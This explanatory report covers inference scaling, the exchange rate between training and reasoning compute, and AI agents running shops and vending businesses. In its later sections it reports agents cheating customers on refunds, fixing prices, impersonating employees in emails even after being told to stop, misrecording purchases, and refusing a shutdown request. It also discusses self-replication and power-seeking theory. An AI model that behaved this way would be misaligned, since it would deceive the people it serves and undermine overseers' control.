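A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours.

The run also tested a larger budget by accident. As Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős*, OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged it at a cheaper model's rates. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. It also solved a third problem for $405, but Epoch AI did not count that solution because it went over the limit. Nearly doubling the budget on every problem therefore added one solution.

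Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the agent, and the total number of solved problems rose to five. The table covers all the attempts, including the original run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
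| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run at its intended budget, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. The results are still substantial. For example, Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about Problem 1, a 1931 problem about how large the numbers in a set must be if no two of its subsets have the same sum.

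Difficulty was also uneven here, as it was for the school-level maths problems. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems it solved, and in none of 172 on 56 others. With the same 7% chance on every attempt, the successes would have been spread over about a dozen problems. Extra attempts helped with problems 548 and 571, where a single attempt would probably have failed, but for most of the set, two to five attempts made no visible difference. The extra attempts were unsystematic, so they don't give a reliable curve of success against spending.

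They also do not show that the other problems were out of reach. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number solved by anyone had risen to 17 by 29 October 2026, with many of the solutions among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. It is hard to say how much of that progress came from larger budgets and how much from better models.

### Where the returns flatten

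Most work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can check whether a business plan or a legal argument is right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that even in software, some incorrect programs pass unit tests, so trying again until a solution passes doesn't guarantee a correct one. Iyengar found on three sets of programming problems that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the tests, presumably because the mistakes were subtler.

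Satisfying a strict verifier can also take a lot of computation. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the prose version could cite. On some of the problems Astra failed, it may therefore have found a proof but been unable to write it in Lean within the budget.

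The sampling formula assumes that attempts fail independently, so errors that all the attempts share are another limit. Changing the model helps only to a limited extent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B come from different companies, but in Iyengar's data their success rates on individual maths problems have a correlation of 0.80. Variety still helped on GAIA, where four attempts by four different models included a right answer for 74.5% of tasks, compared with 69.1% for four attempts by GPT-4.1, even though the other three models were all weaker.

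Judges can also make the same errors as each other. On one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight language models acting as judges. If 70% of judges would accept a wrong answer, a single judge would reject it 30% of the time, but a large panel deciding by majority would almost always accept it. Iyengar found that on these maths problems, adding judges could reduce the share of accepted answers that were right, though this did not happen on the science questions in GPQA.

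Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model has no way to derive. In the *CL-bench* tasks, for example, GPT-5.1 almost always failed without the documents, because the tasks depend on invented rules that cannot be deduced. More attempts also don't help when the model lacks the skill to ever succeed, because when *p* is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. Brown and colleagues gave eight Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any. The researchers suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training.

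Long chains of reasoning can also go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time, and a chain of 500 steps less than 1%. Models can catch some of their mistakes by checking, but checking can also make results worse. In the GAIA experiments, a second model summarised the agent's progress and commented on it. The agent solved 55.8% of tasks without these comments and 55.2% when they came after every step. It solved 53.3% when they came only after steps that a verifier had scored below 8, and 52.1% with a threshold of 5. Only a threshold of 2, which limited the comments to the worst steps, improved the result slightly, to 56.4%. The OPPO team thinks that frequent reflection interrupted the agent's reasoning, especially on tasks of medium difficulty. The differences amount to a few tasks each, so they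 are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that more reflection is always better.

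## How much training can extra reasoning replace?

A developer who wants better answers can train a model for longer or let it reason for longer on each problem. Both take computation, so researchers have tried to measure how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute. The exchange rate is the factor by which inference compute has to rise to keep performance the same when training compute falls to a tenth. If a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 15 times as much inference compute to match the original, the rate is 15.

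Training a model takes far more computation than answering one question. A model with *N* weights needs about 6*N* arithmetic operations for each token it trains on, and about 2*N* for each token it processes in use. Training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² operations, as many as writing three billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Even a thousandfold increase in reasoning on one problem adds little computation compared with a tenfold increase in training, but over billions of questions the extra reasoning can take more.

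### Board games and school mathematics

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) was an early measurement of this trade-off. It used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jones saved 2,800 versions from different stages of training and played about 700 million games between them to rate their strength. For some of the 9 × 9 players, Jones also varied the number of positions searched before each move, from 1 to 512. With ten times as much training, a player needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to the minimum of one position.

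Jones had thought of search as needing much less compute than training, so was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. The likely reason is that search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the experiment and found that the amount of search needed to replace training depends on the strength of play. Weak players needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while strong players needed only about 13 times as much to make up for a fortyfold cut. At perfect play, one could no longer replace the other.

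Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared two language models on competition maths problems. The smaller one, a PaLM 2 model, could search or revise, using the methods described in the previous section. The larger one had about 14 times as many weights and answered once. Both had the same total budget for training and use, so the small model could spend on reasoning what it saved by being small. If the large model has *M* times as many weights, the small one can multiply its usual inference compute by

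*M* + 3(*M* − 1) × (training tokens / tokens written in use)

The first term is the saving on each token in use, and the rest is the saving on training. These are the figures for the study's three workloads when *M* = 14.

| Tokens written in use, per training token | Inference compute for the small model, relative to usual |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The researchers sorted 500 problems into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. For the same total computation, giving the small model extra reasoning usually worked better than using the larger model on the three easiest levels, and sometimes on the fourth, especially when the models had little to write. On the hardest problems, extra reasoning helped very little and the larger model did better. The larger model also had an advantage when the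 models had a lot to write, because the small model then had much less computation available for each problem.

Several features of the study favoured reasoning. The small model had extra fine-tuning for revising and checking answers, the larger one could not reason for longer, and the researchers did not count the compute used for the 2,048 attempts. The larger model also had more parameters but no more training data, which is not the best use of a larger training budget.

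### Estimates for current models

Newer estimates come from comparing many published models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared how many tokens the top models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.

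Both figures fall within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most language tasks. The rate in computation may be lower than the rate in tokens, because models with less training are usually smaller and use fewer operations per token. The models were also made by different developers at different times, so better training methods may explain part of the gap.

In the same data, though, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training scored higher at every token budget. The benefit of extra reasoning also varied by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents.

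Extra reasoning can replace much more training when answers can be checked easily and reliably. For programs with automatic tests and for formal proofs, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. They had seen tradeoffs this large only in those two areas, and expected few economically important tasks to be similar.

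Planning to use a lot of inference compute can also change how a developer should train a model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed the compute budget for repeated attempts, so a model with a tenth of the weights gets ten times as many tries. They trained 106 models and found that a developer who expects to sample repeatedly should train a much smaller model, on far more tokens per weight, than under the common rule of about 20 tokens per weight from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. However, they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, and picking out the right attempt in practice requires a very good verifier. None of their models had more than a billion weights.

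A model can also use extra inference compute by running some of its layers more than once for each token. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tested such a "looped" model with 0.8 billion weights. An ordinary version needed 1.18 times as many training tokens to match the looped model's performance after 5 billion tokens. But looping also increased the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.16 to 1.25, depending on how it is counted. The saving in tokens therefore roughly offset the extra training compute, leaving little to offset the extra compute needed each time the model is used.

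### When longer reasoning is cheaper

Suppose two models give equally good answers. One costs $100 million to train and $0.01 a query to run. The other costs $10 million to train and $0.10 a query to run, because it reasons for longer. For *q* queries, the total costs are $100 million + $0.01*q* and $10 million + $0.10*q*. The totals are equal when $0.09*q* = $90 million, or *q* = one billion.

| Queries | More training | Longer reasoning |
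|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $101 million | $20 million |
| 1 billion | $110 million | $110 million |
| 10 billion | $200 million | $1,010 million |

This example uses an exchange rate of 10. At a rate of 14, the second model would cost $0.14 a query, and the two models' total costs would be equal at about 690 million queries.

A company that expects a billion queries would do better with a model between these two. If the exchange works smoothly, it could spend about $32 million training a model that costs 3.2 cents a query, for a total of about $63 million. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that, at an exchange rate of 10, the cheapest plan spends equal amounts on training and use. At Jones's rate of 15, by the same formula, the cheapest plan spends 54% on training.

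Extra reasoning is therefore best suited to rare, hard problems. A question that comes up once can't justify a larger training run, but it may justify hours of computation. Epoch AI's run on the Erdős problems cost roughly $20,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The problems still have to be within the model's reach, as results at the hardest level in the study by Snell and colleagues show. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to keep inference compute low in mass-market products and to run more capable, more expensive versions for themselves or a few customers.

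### Better reasoning or longer reasoning?

Reasoning models such as o1 scored much higher than earlier models, but they also wrote far more before answering. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, estimated how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer reasoning. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the score by 6 percentage points when the reasoning stayed the same length. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain of 34. On the two other benchmarks he examined, Ord (2025) put the share from longer reasoning at 63% and 92%.

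Reinforcement learning was probably worth more than 6 points. The maze experiment in the previous section showed that a model may have to learn to use a long chain of reasoning before the extra length helps much, so the other 28 points probably needed both the training and the extra tokens. Ord's figures are better understood as showing when the costs arise. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but someone has to pay for 30 times as many tokens on every use.

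*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to treating all growth in token use this way. If a model spends $5 on a job that would cost $50 in human labour, and its successor spends $50 on a job worth $500, the successor costs ten times as much to run but is just as good value. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea. The objection doesn't affect Ord's results on MATH, where the questions stayed the same. It matters more for agents, which have moved to longer tasks.

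Ord also argued that further reinforcement learning would give poor returns. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised scores on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts are weak evidence because they have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. Training methods have probably also improved since o1. In one smaller-scale study, scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute under another method as under GRPO.

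Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning accounts for much of the gain. It mainly disagrees about how long the extra cost will last. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to five in a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of the same capability generally falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

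*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found the same rate of decline on science, maths and software benchmarks, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It attributes roughly a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. That division is uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the contribution of algorithms.

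Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the *best* models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because these models were larger and reasoned for longer. Suppose running a benchmark with this year's best model costs $100. Next year, achieving the same score might cost $10 to $20, while running the new best model might cost $300 to $1,800. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress was associated with higher spending, which supports Ord's view. The share was much smaller for competition maths and software.

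So people who always want the best model keep paying high prices, which others can avoid by settling for last year's capability. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that the price gap will widen if demand for computing keeps growing, because the most capable models will become more expensive while cheaper ones quickly catch up with today's best.

Estimates of how fast prices fall vary a lot. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Within GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7 for the lowest. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them and, as Epoch AI points out, tend to be more brittle in other work.

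### Making the gains permanent

A frozen model loses what it worked out once the harness clears its context, so it must repeat the same reasoning when another user asks the same question. Snell counts this repetition among the main disadvantages of inference compute compared with training. Saved notes can avoid some of it. Training can go further by building the result into the weights, so that the model needs less reasoning for a whole class of problems.

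AlphaZero, for example, uses a network that assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. A search then explores promising moves and the replies to them, and uses the results to produce better probabilities. The program plays games against itself, choosing moves with this search, and gradient descent trains the network to predict the search's probabilities and the winner of each game. The improved network then guides the next round of search, which starts from better probabilities and so finds better moves.

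Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 0.2 and the search raises it to 0.7. In the one-weight model from the first section, the slope of the error is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. One training step with a step size of 1 raises the network's probability to 0.29, and further steps bring it close to 0.7. The network can now find the move without a search, and the next search can focus on what happens after that move. Starting from random play, Jones's version learned to play perfectly on a 9 × 9 Hex board in just under three hours on one graphics card.

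Anthony and colleagues developed the same idea independently and called it expert iteration. The slow search is the expert, and the network learns to imitate it. With language models, the search can be many attempts at a problem. A verifier picks out the correct ones, the model trains on them, and the process repeats. The maze models in the previous section learned to backtrack this way.

Training a model on its own correct solutions can reduce the cost of finding more. If a model solves a type of problem on 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $0.10, a correct solution costs an average of $5. If training on those solutions raises the success rate to 20%, the average falls to $0.50. The savings can fund the next round of the loop, on harder problems that the model still solves on only 2% of attempts.

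Reinforcement learning for reasoning models follows much the same loop, so it includes a good deal of inference, but it also learns from failed attempts. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes this "inference-during-training" from the inference that serves users. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass through the network to write each token, another to compare it with a reference model, and then the training step. With the usual estimates of 2*N*, 2*N* and 6*N* operations respectively, writing the attempts takes a fifth of the total computation.

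Developers also use a large model's reasoning to train smaller ones, which is one reason the price of a given capability falls so fast. Context distillation can shorten reasoning too. In one of Snell's examples, a model adds eight-digit numbers step by step, then trains on its own results to give the sum directly. It is less clear how far the leading companies have taken the full loop, in which each model's longest reasoning trains a better successor. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this loop are in place, since models are getting smaller for their training budgets and inference is getting cheaper, but public data don't show the loop.

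The loop works less well for language models than for board games because the rules of a game always determine who won. In most other work, the verifier makes mistakes, and training on the answers it accepts teaches the model those mistakes. In the earlier example where 2% of attempts were right and the verifier passed 5% of the wrong ones, 71% of the accepted answers were wrong.

A board-game program that plays itself also gets an opponent that improves exactly as fast as it does, whereas a set of maths problems stays the same. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all succeed or all fail, so developers have to keep supplying new problems that it solves some of the time. Extra reasoning produced few right answers to the hardest problems in the study by Snell and colleagues, so it would also have supplied few to train on.

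Imitation can also reproduce the style of a better answer without the ability behind it. Snell describes experiments in which weaker language models were trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but more training of this kind did not close the remaining gap, and the models got worse at factual questions. Starting from a larger model helped much more. These results apply to broad imitation, but training on one specific task worked better.

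Finally, some reasoning is too long to compress. A network probably can't follow a long series of moves with the coloured cups in a single pass, however much it trains. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often need more steps, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to help models fit more steps into each pass. A model that has learned to avoid the dead ends it met while writing a program still has to write the program.

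## Can an AI system gain money and computing power, and turn them into capability?

Longer reasoning and further training both cost money, which normally comes from a developer or a customer. An AI agent that earned more than it cost to run could pay for them itself. Since 2025, agents have run a few small businesses with other people's capital and a lot of human help, and most of those businesses have lost money.

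### What money can buy

The simplest thing an agent can buy is more inference compute. This lets it reason for longer or make more attempts at a problem, though with the diminishing returns described earlier. It can also run more copies of itself, which gets more done at the same level of skill.

Extra copies can improve the work if they specialise. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude models ran small shops in the company's offices. A second agent took over custom clothing and other branded goods, which worked well, partly because the original shopkeeper could then concentrate on food and drink. A third agent, made chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. The same model ran both the chief executive and the shopkeeper, so they shared many blind spots.

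Money also buys tools and data. The shop had lost a lot of money on engraved tungsten cubes. They became much easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs, the start-up that built the shops with Anthropic, bought a laser etching machine. An agent can also pay people to do work that its tools can't. Luna, an agent that manages a real shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a summary of a Bloomberg report.

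An AI system can also pay for a stronger model, at least for the hardest parts of a job. Anthropic's shopkeeper moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and its results improved a great deal. Its tools and instructions also changed over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model.

Finally, money can pay for further training by gradient descent, though most agents could not buy this for themselves. Anthropic controls Claude's weights, so Luna's revenue could pay for more use of Claude but not for retraining it. An agent built on a model with public weights could train a small adapter cheaply, but training a new leading model would cost far more than any of these shops has earned.

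People chose and paid for nearly all the improvements in Project Vend. The project is evidence that resources help an agent, but little evidence that an agent would choose the right ones to buy.

### Why most goals make resources useful

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources unless its designers specifically prevented this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate aims, including acquiring resources, self-preservation and better reasoning, raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. For example, more computers would help both a system for curing a disease and a system for winning at chess.

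Suppose, for example, that a system can either act at once, which leads to one possible outcome, or earn money first, which makes three other outcomes possible. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 75% chance that its favourite requires earning money first. If money made 99 other outcomes possible instead of three, the chance would be 99%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

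The main objection is that a trained system will not necessarily seek resources just because they are useful. The count concerns the best plan for a goal picked at random. Training does not pick goals at random, and it may produce a system that follows learned habits and never looks for the best plan. Getting resources also takes time and effort, so an agent with an hour to book a restaurant gains nothing by first trying to make a million dollars.

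The objection is weaker when people tell an agent to make money, or reward it for doing so in training, because the agent then has a direct reason to seek resources. Even then, the tests of AI shopkeepers have had mixed results, with some models giving their stock away and others cheating their customers.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for a Fortune conference. When a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person, it refused. It had also refused requests for firearms and rejected a forged letter of authorisation. The refusal to shut down resembles the self-preservation Bostrom describes, but it is weak evidence of a drive to survive, because the agent's owner would presumably want it to ignore a shutdown order from someone who was only there to test it.

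### Profits in a simulation

Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, according to a summary of the rules, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

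In a simulated vending machine business in early 2026, GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later averaged $11,182 in a version where three models ran competing machines, though the two versions are not strictly comparable. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so even the best of these results is less than a fifth of that.

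Growth from $500 to $8,017 in a year is sixteenfold, or an average gain of about $21 a day. A vending machine holds only so much stock and has only so many passers-by, so most of the money an agent accumulates probably earns nothing further instead of compounding.

It is less clear whether these are profits before or after the cost of computation. According to the summary of the rules, a run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, and the agent's instructions include a charge of $100 per million. If the charge applies to all of them, an agent pays $6,000 to $10,000 for its computation, and the final balance is what remains. But the price is part of the simulation, so the balance doesn't show whether the agent could pay its real bill.

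Some of the profit also came from conduct that would cause trouble in a real business. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar but kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". It also agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Simulated customers don't sue or warn their friends, so the simulation probably makes cheating look more profitable than it is.

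### Real shops in offices

The first phase of Project Vend, in early 2025, used a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the agent had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The agent lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, gave some items away, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When an employee pointed out that it was offering a 25% staff discount even though nearly all its customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days. Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on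 poor tools and instructions. It also suspected that training to be a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests, even when keeping the money would have served its assigned goal.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. The chief executive had less effect than its messages suggested. Discounts fell by about 80% after its appointment, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

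The agents still made serious errors of judgement. They nearly signed a contract to supply onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. People delivered the goods, filled the shelves and stepped in to help the agents with difficult customers. Anthropic does not say what the computation or this labour cost, so better margins on sales do not show that the business covered its costs.

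Futurism reports that an agent tested at the Wall Street Journal's offices started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The journalists were trying to get free goods from it, as many people online would if an agent controlled money.

Lichtenberg reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought the vending business at Anthropic had become so good that humans could not do much better. This seems to conflict with his company's estimate of what people could earn in its own simulation. Andon Labs also has a commercial interest, since it now offers other businesses a platform for running a company with agents. But Petersson accepted that agents are best suited to simple operations. The agent that supplied the Fortune conference lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in together,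 recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before.

### A shop and a café on the open market

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that Luna manages, is a larger test with ordinary customers. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a payment card and instructions to make a profit. The shop opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, games and snacks. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders said they wanted to find out what an agent can and cannot handle, rather than to make money from retail.

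etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after about five months. Customers had spent about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the AI alone. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who gave the same balance but wrote that revenue was far below the cost of the AI. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relies on the New York Times, gives a loss of $62,000 after four months, which would leave $38,000. Perhaps the reports count different costs, or one writer confused the money lost with the money left.

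The true loss is probably more than $40,000. If the $20,000 from customers went into the same account, the shop spent about $60,000 in five months. Rent comes to $37,500 and the AI bill to $20,000, which would leave only $2,500 for stock, wages and decorating. So the balance must omit some costs, possibly including wages, since Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

The AI bill alone would have used up everything customers paid, before the cost of the goods. If the goods cost half their selling price, an assumption for illustration, the shop made $10,000 on its sales and spent $20,000 on AI, so each dollar of compute brought back $0.50 before rent and wages. But if the cost of the same capability drops fivefold in a year, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate in the previous section, five months of Luna would cost about $4,000. Rent would then be the larger problem.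 Luna estimated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life, but $20,000 in five months is about $130 a day.

Luna's mistakes were often mundane. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, including some that left no staff on duty, so the shop had to close.

Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, an example of the external-memory problem in which a note exists but the system doesn't retrieve it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before anyone acted. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and human staff reviewed and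 carried out the decision. Another employee said the job was almost like running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), the café had taken in more than $5,700 by early May, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. Mona also signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an employee's name, because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that after Andon Labs told Mona to stop, it did the same with a different employee's name.

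### Self-replication

An agent with its own money could rent machines and openly run more copies of itself. Researchers also worry about self-replication without permission, in which a system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there outside its developer's control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured several of the skills this would take, each separately and in a controlled environment. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the success rate had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute still judged that a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed.

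Both findings can be true because a real attempt needs many steps to succeed in a row. If an attempt had six steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, it would succeed only 0.6⁶ = 4.7% of the time. With a 90% chance for each step, it would succeed 53% of the time. Moderate progress on the separate skills could therefore make an attempt much more likely to succeed, and the institute's judgement, which concerned the models of 2025, may not hold for later ones. In a real attempt, the steps would not be independent, and people would be trying to stop the system.

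Passing such tests on request also doesn't show that a model would try to copy itself unprompted. Copies that escaped would still need computers to run on. Unless they used machines without paying, they would have to earn enough to cover the rent, which Luna has not managed even with a shop on a busy street, a legal owner and human staff.

### A reinvestment example

Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and spends all its money on compute every month. If each dollar returns *g* dollars, the agent has $1,000 × *g*^*t* after *t* months. For invented returns of $1.10 and $0.90 per dollar, its money changes as follows.

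| Months | $1.10 back per dollar | $0.90 back per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 6 | $1,772 | $531 |
| 12 | $3,138 | $282 |
| 24 | $9,850 | $80 |

At $1.10, the money doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.10 = 7.3 months and grows tenfold in about 24 months. At $0.90, half of it is gone in 6.6 months. Exponential growth from a small sum is slow at first, so even at $1.10 the agent would need about ten years to turn $1,000 into $100 million, the invented cost of the larger training run in the previous section.

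Cheaper compute helps at first. If the price falls by 20%, each dollar buys 1.25 times as much, so a return of $0.90 rises to $1.125 and a shrinking business starts to grow. But rivals can buy the same compute and often use the same models, so they can charge customers less. If competition lowers the price of an agent's work by 5% a month while its costs stay the same, its return falls from $1.10 to $1.045 after one month and $0.993 after two, and it loses money from then on. An agent can stay profitable for longer if it has something its rivals lack, such as private data or loyal customers.

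Rivals can also agree not to compete, as in the Vending-Bench test with three models. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others but soon sold below it.

Banks and cloud-computing companies check who their customers are. These checks are little trouble for an agent with a legitimate owner, because the owner can open the accounts and sign the contracts, as Andon Labs did for Luna. An agent acting alone could lose everything whenever a company closed its account. If the risk of this is 5% a month, average monthly growth falls from 10% to 4.5%, and the average doubling time rises from 7.3 to 15.7 months. But the average is a poor guide to the most likely result, because the agent has a 71% chance of losing everything within 24 months.

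Diminishing returns can stop growth. The example so far assumes that $10,000 of compute earns ten times as much as $1,000, but the best customers and easiest jobs run out. Suppose instead that doubling the compute raises revenue by only 74%, so that revenue is proportional to compute to the power of 0.8. Measured in thousands of dollars, the agent's money *x* becomes 1.10 × *x*^0.8 a month later. Growth stops when the two amounts are equal, at *x* = 1.10⁵, or about $1,611. The agent still earns $1.10 per dollar on its first $1,000, but its money never doubles. To keep growing, the agent would have to find new kinds of work or get better at the work it has.

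### The loop that runs through companies

AI companies already turn revenue into capability on a far larger scale. They use what customers pay for a model, along with money from investors, to buy chips, hire researchers, collect data and train a better model, which attracts more customers. The roughly $20,000 that the shop spent on running Luna is part of this loop, because it was revenue for Anthropic.

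People make the important decisions in the company loop, including what to train and whether to release it. Companies also have advantages that an independent agent lacks, such as a legal identity, a credit record and long-term contracts with suppliers. Much of the improvement they buy comes through gradient descent, which changes a model's weights, whereas an agent that spent its profits on longer reasoning or more copies would keep the same weights.

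The company loop can grow without being profitable. Suppose again that each dollar of compute brings back only $0.90, but investors add $200 every month. A company that starts with $1,000 has $1,100 after one month and $1,190 after two, and its budget approaches a limit of $200/(1 − 0.90) = $2,000, twice what it started with. Rapid growth in a company's compute therefore doesn't prove that its AI earns more than it costs.

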